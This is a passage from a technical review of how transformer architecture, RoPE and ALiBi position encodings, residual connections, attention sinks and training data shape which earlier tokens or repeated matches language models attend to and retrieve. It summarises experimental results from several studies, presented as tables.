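where c is a constant that depends on the model's weights. The peak has no simple formula, but it moves farther back as layers are added and closer as the frequency rises. With 32 layers, a frequency of 0.0001 and an amplitude of 10, we calculate a peak about 17,600 tokens back.

Even this probably overstates the decay. Because the penalty depends on the square of the distance, a path made of short steps has a smaller total penalty than one long step. One step of 100 tokens contributes 10,000 to the sum of squares, while two steps of 50 contribute 5,000. Wu and colleagues' upper bound halves the exponent to allow for this, which is enough for two steps but not for 32. In a long text, a head with this channel attends about 2,500 tokens back on average, so 32 layers could reach back about 80,000 tokens. That is longer than any text the theorem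 covers, so influence would be greatest at the start of the text.

Like the lemma, the theorem doesn't apply to heads that use faster channels or whose scores peak far from the query.

### Identical items at two positions

Wu and colleagues tested these predictions on small attention-only networks with one head per layer, followed by a classifier. Each input had eight items, each followed by its label, and then a query item. The network had to give the label of the item in the same class as the query. They tested the network on classes it had never seen, so it had to find the answer in the input.

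In the training data for the first experiment, the correct item was equally likely to be at any position. The test inputs contained the same item vector at two positions with different labels, much like our two matches. Wu and colleagues compared the network's accuracy when the correct label was at the earlier position and when it was at the later one. They did this for the first, middle and last items, with 10,000 inputs for each arrangement and five training runs.

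Adding layers strengthened the preference for the earlier item under every encoding. RoPE weakened this preference and ALiBi weakened it much more, as the theory predicts. However, the ALiBi models used a single slope of 0.8, which is steeper than any of the eight default slopes and subtracts 12.8 from the first item's score when the query is 16 tokens away. How much ALiBi and RoPE differ therefore depends partly on that choice of slope.

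The second experiment used two-layer networks and training data in which the correct item was always either first or last. With RoPE or the original transformer's wave-like position vectors, the networks learned to favour both ends and did worse in the middle. With the causal mask and no position encoding, they learned to favour only the beginning. The mask had a similar effect whether the correct item was always first, always in the middle or always last, while the position encodings let the networks learn to favour whichever position the data favoured.

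Training data can therefore create a recency preference, but these networks needed a position encoding to learn it. The dip in the middle appeared only when the data favoured both ends. Wu and colleagues ask whether natural text has a similar bias, since writers often put important information at the beginning or end.

Wu and colleagues also take the result as evidence against Kazemnejad and colleagues' hypothesis that a model with no position encoding can use the causal mask to imitate one. That conclusion seems too strong, because Kazemnejad and colleagues' proof relies on a network's ability to compute general functions of a token's vector, and Wu and colleagues' networks have nothing between their attention layers that could do this.

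### Adding residual connections

Real transformers have residual connections, which let a token keep its own information without passing through attention. If each layer's output is half the vector it received and half the result of attention, the shares of influence in our four-token example change from 52%, 27%, 15% and 6% to 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%. The last token now has the most influence, followed by the first, and the third has the least.

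Herasimchyk and colleagues generalise this by giving each layer its own attention share λ:

new vector = (1 − λ) × old vector + λ × result of attention

They prove that, under a condition that measured attention patterns nearly satisfy, each added layer either moves influence towards earlier tokens or leaves it unchanged. Lowering λ or using an encoding that favours later keys, such as ALiBi, moves influence towards recent tokens.

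They also show that the collapse onto the first token returns if the sum of λ over infinitely many layers grows without limit. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some influence. A constant λ of 1% still leads to collapse eventually, but real models have few enough layers for the size of λ to matter. After 32 layers with λ at 1%, 72% of the last token's information has never passed through attention. With λ at 50%, that share is close to zero.

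To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues studied five ALiBi models and five RoPE models, ranging from 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They estimated λ for each layer from the lengths of the vectors, then predicted how much each position in a 256-token text would influence the next-word prediction. For ALiBi, they set all content scores to zero, so the attention patterns came only from the mask and the slopes. They couldn't do this for RoPE, which acts through the queries and keys, so they averaged the models' actual attention patterns over many texts and included the value vectors' contribution.

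They compared the predictions with gradients, which measure how much a small change to each input token's embedding changes the probability of the predicted word. The measured curves were mostly U-shaped. The error is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length.

| Model of influence | Average error | In a 256-token text |
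|---|---|---|
| Attention only (λ = 1) | 0.62 | 158 tokens |
| Equal parts (λ = 1/2) | 0.60 | 153 tokens |
| Measured λ for each layer | 0.09 | 23 tokens |

These averages cover all ten models on three collections of text. Measured values of λ also gave the smallest error on texts of 2,048 tokens, though sometimes by a small margin. In BLOOM 7B, for example, the error was 0.14 with the measured values and 0.15 with λ set to one half.

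In a further test, Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied the output of every attention layer in six of the models by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted how influence would shift. They got the direction right in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. In BLOOM 7B, a factor of 1.2 raised the first 26 positions' share of influence by 0.8 percentage points; the prediction was 1.4.

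The ALiBi results are particularly convincing because the theory predicts the curves without using content scores. The RoPE predictions rely on attention patterns already shaped by training, so they show how influence builds up over layers but not how much of it comes from the encoding.

### Influence before training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, objects that Herasimchyk and colleagues take λ from trained models, so they can't separate the effects of architecture from those of learning. He instead studies networks with random weights, where query-key scores are near zero and each token therefore spreads its attention almost evenly. RoPE doesn't change this, because it creates no trend with distance for random vectors.

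For attention alone, he derives a closed formula for influence in the limit of very long texts. If x is a token's position as a fraction of the text's length, its influence relative to the average is

(ln(1/x))^(layers − 1) ÷ (layers − 1)!

With one layer, the formula gives 1 at every position, so no position has an advantage. With two layers, it gives ln(1/x), which is 4.6 at one hundredth of the way into the text and 0.69 in the middle. For our matches at positions 900 and 990, it gives 0.105 and 0.010, and their ratio is close to the one we found by adding up paths. With 24 layers, the formula puts nearly all the influence within the first 1/2,048 of the text, which is the first token of a 2,048-token text.

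Residual connections add a spike at the last token, equal to (1 − λ)^layers if λ is the same in every layer. They also add paths that use attention in only some of the layers. The spike covers one position, whereas trained models favour a wider range of recent tokens. Chowdhury finds that this range is roughly the last 10–15% of the text in Qwen2.

He describes the middle of the text as a "dead zone" whose influence shrinks with the factorial of the number of layers. This is right for attention alone, but paths that skip layers make the dip much shallower. We calculate from his formula that, with 24 layers, the middle gets about 0.0001 times the average influence when λ is 50% and almost half the average when λ is 10%.

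Chowdhury measured gradients in an untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers and 500 million parameters, on texts of 2,048 tokens. The ranking of positions by influence had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking the theory predicted, and removing RoPE hardly changed it. Untrained GPT-2 models also had U-shaped curves. In the trained Qwen2, the curve kept its overall shape but had sharp peaks where one document ended and another began. The ratio between its highest and lowest points rose with training from about 100 to about 1,000.

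This is good evidence that a U-shape doesn't need training or RoPE, but it doesn't support Chowdhury's broader claim that efforts to modify encodings, including ALiBi, misunderstand the problem. ALiBi's penalty is present before training, so an untrained ALiBi model wouldn't spread its attention evenly. Training can also give RoPE heads strong preferences that random weights lack. Neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues claim that gradients directly measure how well a model retrieves information from each position.

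### Attention sinks and earliest matches

An attention sink involves high attention weights within a single head. The path effect can occur without such weights. In the four-token example, every query gives the first token the same weight as every other visible token. Wu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the structure behind the path effect also explains sinks. Their two-layer networks developed sinks at the first token without any position encoding or positional bias in the data. With a shared prefix, sinks formed on all the prefix tokens, as Gu and colleagues had found in language models.

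The match is suggestive, but the collapse theorem alone can't explain why a head learns to give the first token a large weight. One reason may be that the first token is easy to recognise. It can't receive information from other tokens through attention, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes, yet every later token can attend to it. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the first attention layer separates the first token's vector from the others, and that a few neurons then make this vector unusually long. Heads in later layers attend strongly to the first token.

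The same neurons respond to long runs of one repeated token, and these runs can attract as much attention as the first token of an ordinary text. This makes sense because a token preceded only by copies of itself gets nearly the same result from attention as a token with nothing before it. Tests that fill the context with one repeated token may therefore partly measure this mechanism.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful because they stop a model from mixing its tokens too much. A head that attends mostly to a first token with a tiny value vector adds little to the query's token, so the residual connection leaves that token mostly unchanged. Multiplying the attention weights through the layers would therefore greatly overstate the first token's influence. But sinks may not always be this inert. *BOS Summary* (2026)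 cites an analysis that found they contain global information that affects the model's output.

Neither a sink nor the path effect requires a head to score the earliest match highest. Wu and colleagues' test with identical items measures a whole network's accuracy, so an advantage for the earlier item could come from the number of paths, a sink or a learned preference. A sink is a particular concern when one of the two items is first in the text. Comparing the middle and last items avoids that problem, and the gap between them was notably smaller.

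## Which occurrence trained language models retrieve

Wu and colleagues trained small networks for their test with identical items. Bajaj and colleagues ran a similar test on published language models, using their recurring-anchor prompts, in which the occurrences differ only in position.

### One token repeated among random tokens

In the main version, ten random tokens separate each anchor from the next. An induction head at the anchor that ends the prompt can match all the earlier anchors, so the token after each one is a candidate for the next token. With ten repeats, the earlier anchors are 11 to 110 tokens back, close to the distances in our running example.

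A single prompt would be weak evidence, because a model may find some tokens more likely than others regardless of context. Bajaj and colleagues typically averaged over 5,000 prompts, each with new random tokens, so every candidate position held the same mix of tokens on average. Any remaining difference between the candidates must come from their positions.

The four transformers tested, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, all use RoPE. All four gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed an anchor, but they favoured different occurrences. Mistral favoured late ones. In Gemma, the highest peak was in the middle of the prompt when there were few repeats, and moved towards the end as repeats increased.

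The four models favour different occurrences, so RoPE can't be the sole cause, but their disagreement doesn't show how much it contributes. RoPE acts through phases and amplitudes that each model learns, and the models also differ in their training data and architecture. The three state-space and recurrent models in the study varied too. Falcon-Mamba favoured early occurrences, while RecurrentGemma favoured those at both ends.

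Gemma's peak could move because the model favours matches at a fixed distance, for example about 33 tokens back. With six repeats, the first anchor is 66 tokens before the last one, so the favoured match is exactly in the middle. With 20 repeats, the first anchor is 220 tokens before the last one, so the favoured match is 85% of the way through the prompt. A RoPE head whose score peaks at a fixed distance would behave like this, with neither a recency nor a primacy preference. One could test this explanation by checking whether the peak stays the same number of tokens from the end as the prompt grows.

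### Five episodes that share a token

In their second experiment, Bajaj and colleagues used prompts whose content identifies the right occurrence. Each prompt contains five "episodes" of three tokens: a context token unique to the episode, an anchor that all five share, and a unique target. About 200 random tokens separate consecutive episodes. The prompt ends with the context token and anchor of one episode, and the model should predict that episode's target. They averaged the results over 500 arrangements of the random tokens.

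Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and RecurrentGemma gave the correct target the highest probability for most episodes. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable, particularly for episodes near the end. The targets of the other four episodes often had smaller peaks in probability, which suggests that the shared anchor still attracted some attention.

Position also affected how strongly the models retrieved the correct target. Content mostly determined which target won, but position changed the size of its lead. Bajaj and colleagues summarise retrieval as weakest for episodes in the middle, but their account of individual models looks more like recency. In Llama, Mistral, Qwen and RecurrentGemma, the correct peak was generally highest for episodes near the end and lower for earlier ones.

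### Removing induction heads

To find out which heads produce these peaks, Bajaj and colleagues ranked each transformer's heads by how strongly they behave like induction heads. They disabled the top 1, 10, 50 or 100, and compared the effect with disabling the same number of randomly chosen other heads. The table shows by how many percentage points the average probability of the tokens after the anchors fell in the first experiment.

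| Model | 100 induction heads off | 100 random heads off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0224 | −0.0002 | 0.0226 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0059 | 0.0000 | 0.0059 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0079 | 0.0032 | 0.0048 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0015 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 |

Disabling induction heads reduced the probability by more than disabling random heads in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and number of heads. The exceptions were Qwen with one head disabled and Gemma with one or ten. The median difference was only 0.0035 percentage points. Small values are unsurprising with random text, since guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens would give each one a probability of 0.001%. These are absolute changes, so they don't show what share of the original peaks disappeared.

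In the episode experiment, disabling induction heads often spread the probability over the targets of several episodes, but disabling 50 or 100 random heads sometimes disturbed the predictions too.

These results support the idea that induction heads copy the token after an earlier match. They are much less informative about why Mistral copies from a late match. An induction head could favour late occurrences because of its rotary phases or because other layers make the later keys match slightly better, and removing the head would weaken the peaks in either case.

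### When a longer match looks like recency

In the episode experiment, the correct episode matches the last two tokens of the prompt, while the others match only one. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured how much this difference matters in ordinary prose by recording the attention of all 1,024 heads in a version of Mistral 7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels.

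Oskin measured attention to keys that come directly after a repeat of the query's recent tokens. He divided the attention on each such key by the head's average attention at the same distance. The result, called the lift, is 1 if the repeat makes no difference. Any general tendency to attend to nearby tokens cancels out because it affects both numbers equally. The averages below weight each head by the attention it gives to tokens other than sinks.

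| Length of the repeated stretch | Lift |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.71 |
| 2 tokens | 3.80 |
| 3 tokens or more | 4.6 |

At the same distance, a key after a two-token repeat gets about 2.2 times as much attention as a key after a one-token repeat. Some heads respond far more strongly. In one head in layer 18, the lift rises from 21 to 176. Of the 107 heads with a lift of at least 3 for one-token repeats, 101 respond at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer ones. Restricting the count to keys at least 65 tokens back changes the results very little.

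A head that responds to match length is easy to mistake for one that favours recent tokens. Suppose a text ends with "Dr Ada", and the model must continue with one of two surnames that appeared earlier.

| Text | Surname after the latest "Ada" | Surname after the longest match |
|---|---|---|
| "Ada Park ... Dr Ada Cole ... Dr Ada" | Cole | Cole |
| "Dr Ada Cole ... Ada Park ... Dr Ada" | Park | Cole |

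In the first text, a head that favours long matches and a head that favours recent occurrences both retrieve "Cole", so only the second text distinguishes them. If writers tend to repeat whole phrases within a passage, nearby occurrences will have longer matches on average. A plot of attention against distance will then show a preference for recent occurrences even when distance itself has no effect.

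A ratio of 2.2 corresponds to a score gap of about 0.8, although this is rough because it comes from averages over many heads. In our running example, if the match at position 900 continued a two-token repeat and the one at 990 only a one-token repeat, this gap would favour the farther match, while the distance penalty in ALiBi's flattest head favours the nearer one by only 0.35. Bajaj and colleagues' first experiment avoids this problem because the tokens before each anchor are random, so longer matches are extremely rare.

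Some heads also favour one occurrence over another based on content that exact repeats don't reveal. Oskin selected 16 "reader heads" that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, and used the occurrence they favoured to predict the model's next word. He selected the heads on half of the novels and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. In both tests, copying the token after the favoured occurrence improved a simple word-based predictor's agreement with the model by about 1.6 percentage points. Always copying the token after the latest occurrence improved it by only 0.6 and 0.7 points.

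He then examined cases in which the reader heads led to the right prediction but the occurrence with the longest match did not. The heads had selected the latest occurrence in only 40% and 35% of these cases. The occurrence they selected was usually from the same scene or about the same person. These percentages don't apply to the heads' selections in general, because the subset excludes every case in which the longest match gave the right answer. But they show that a Mistral model can select an earlier occurrence when the content favours it. This is compatible with the preference for late occurrences in the anchor test, where the text is random and gives the model little besides position to select by.

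### Repeated keys after training on unique ones

Brösamle trained two-layer softmax transformers with RoPE on a task that gave no reason to favour either the latest or the earliest match. Each input listed token pairs, then repeated the first token of each pair in random order, and the model had to supply each token's partner. Every first token appeared in only one pair, and the right pair was equally likely to be anywhere in the list.

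The test then broke this rule. It paired each of 64 first tokens with four different partners and put the 256 pairs in random order. The table shows the probability the models gave each partner, averaged over three training runs. The figures for the third pairing are the probability left after subtracting the other columns. Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent model with a fixed-size memory and no position encoding.

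| Model | First pairing | Second | Third | Latest | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with RoPE | 0.5% | 3.7% | 17.2% | 52.8% | 25.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 9.3% | 13.8% | 15.9% | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| Latest exact match | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.6% | 0.2% |

The softmax models favoured recent pairings, giving the latest one about 100 times as much probability as the first. This preference may not be due to RoPE, even though the training task was neutral about position, because the test sequences were also longer than those in training. With 64 pairs, a test sequence has 577 tokens, compared with 193 in training.

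We calculate that the latest pairing was on average about 134 tokens before the query, the third 237, the second 340 and the first 443. The latest was therefore usually the only one at a distance that occurred in training. The softmax models may have favoured it because their retrieval fails at unfamiliar distances. A quarter of the probability went to unrelated tokens, which suggests that something did fail. Using fewer first tokens, so that all four pairings fit within 193 tokens, would show whether the models still favour the latest pairing when all the distances are familiar.

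### What training rewards

Language models train on ordinary text, which may reward attention to recent tokens whatever the position encoding. Rahimi and colleagues found that each layer's pattern of influence by position was almost the same from text to text, with correlations above 0.99 in longer windows. They also found that the bias towards recent tokens grows with depth in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which use learned position vectors, and in Phi-2, which uses RoPE. Since this trend appeared with both encodings, it probably has a cause that the models share, such as the statistics of text or their residual connections.

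Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, varied what the training tasks required. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from random weights on two tasks from research on human memory, using lists of 64 nouns.

In free recall, the model must output the whole list in any order, so every position matters equally. In running span, it must output the last n items, where a cue sets n from 1 to 7. If each n is equally likely, the model needs the last item in every trial, the fourth-last in four trials out of seven, and never needs the eighth-last. A third task combines the two.

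| Training task | Result |
|---|---|
| Free recall | Near-perfect recall, usually starting from the beginning of the list |
| Running span | Better recall of items closer to the end |
| Both | GPT-2 models recall the middle least well; Llama recalls almost everything but tends to start from either end |

The recency effect follows from what the running span task rewards. It appeared in both GPT-2, which uses learned position vectors, and Llama, which uses RoPE. Wu and colleagues' small networks also learned whichever position bias their training data had, whether they used sinusoidal position vectors or RoPE.

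Primacy is harder to explain because free recall rewards all positions equally. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that the causal mask causes it and trained two other kinds of model for comparison. A recurrent network, which reads the list one item at a time into its internal state, also tended to start from the first item and recalled the early items best. T5, whose encoder lets tokens attend in both directions, was about equally likely to start from any position.

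The recurrent network has a primacy effect without a rotary encoding or a causal attention mask, so neither is necessary. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that one-way processing is necessary. That is plausible, but T5 also has a separate encoder and decoder and a different position encoding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the direction of processing.

They also tested the role of attention sinks by disrupting attention in layers with a strong sink at the first token. This reduced free recall, especially for the first item, and removed the U-shape in the combined task for the GPT-2 models. It had no significant effect on running span. Disrupting attention to other positions reduced recall only near those positions. Sinks therefore seem important for recalling a whole list, although the intervention affected entire layers and may have disturbed other heads.

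A similar pattern appeared when the models had to continue a short sequence copied from the list, a task closer to ordinary next-token prediction. When half of the prompts came from anywhere in the list and half came mostly from near its end, the GPT-2 models did worst on prompts from the middle. Llama's performance dropped much less there.

None of these tasks requires the model to choose between two copies of the same item. They show that training demands can produce position effects in recall, but a model could recall recent items better without giving a higher score to the nearer of two equal matches.

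### Changing only the encoding

To isolate the effect of the position encoding, an experiment has to train models that differ only in their encoding, with the same size, training data and training schedule. The data must not reward retrieving either the latest or the earliest match. In the test, the repeated text before each competing match must be equally long, and neither match should be at the first position, where attention sinks form. All distances in the test should also have occurred in training.

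Wu and colleagues' first experiment comes closest to this, but it used small attention-only networks. Other studies vary only the encoding, but they train models on a task that rewards retrieving one particular occurrence. They test whether an encoding lets a model learn a preference, and can't show which preference it would develop without that reward.

*Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) tests two-layer softmax models that have the same number of parameters and differ only in their position encoding. Each model reads a list in which every key appears twice with different values, and it must return the later value. All the models were trained with 128 keys, and some tests used longer lists.

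| Encoding | 128 keys | 256 keys | 384 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 50.6% | 49.9% |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 40.3% |
| RoPE, base 500 | 99.1% | 67.0% | 14.0% |

Without an encoding, the model is right about half the time, as we would expect if it finds both matches but can't tell which came later. When each key appears only once, it scores 100% even on sequences eight times as long as those in training, so it can find keys. With RoPE, the model learns to choose the later value almost perfectly at the trained length, but its accuracy falls quickly beyond it. The models contain a short convolution, which mixes each token with its immediate neighbours and can act as a previous-token head.

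*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) makes a similar comparison on a task called Local Count, which suits a recency preference. With ordinary softmax attention, models with RoPE, ALiBi or no encoding all scored above 99% at the training length of 128 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, the ALiBi model still scored 100%, while the RoPE model scored 17.3% and the model without an encoding scored 4.6%. However, the model without an encoding had also developed a recency bias by its third layer, so a recency preference in a trained model doesn't prove that the encoding caused it.

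A built-in preference for recent tokens is less useful when the task calls for an older match. *PaTH Attention* (2025) extends Tan and colleagues' task, in which variables change value, so that a model must return a variable's latest, second-latest, third-latest or fourth-latest value. Stick-breaking attention and the Forgetting Transformer, which both favour the nearer of two equal matches, struggled with the extended task. PaTH, an encoding that transforms queries and keys according to the tokens between them, succeeded up to the third-latest value.

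We found no comparison of this kind among large language models, which would take a lot of compute to retrain with each encoding. It takes less compute to keep one trained model and change only the positions that RoPE assigns to its stored keys. Oskin did this with Mistral 7B, using texts that contained a seven-digit code for the model to retrieve. The model still retrieved the code under 25 different changes to the positions of distant keys, including one that gave them all the same position. Its retrieval got worse only when he moved the code beyond the trained range or to distance zero.

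These tests had a single correct code, so they show that the model can find a distant match without its exact position. Testing for a recency preference would require two equally good matches whose rotary positions the experimenter could swap. Swapping them would still not remove all information about the matches' original order. When all distant keys shared one position, the model still correctly answered 75% of 40 questions about which of two distant mentions came first, so the keys and values themselves must already have contained some information about order.
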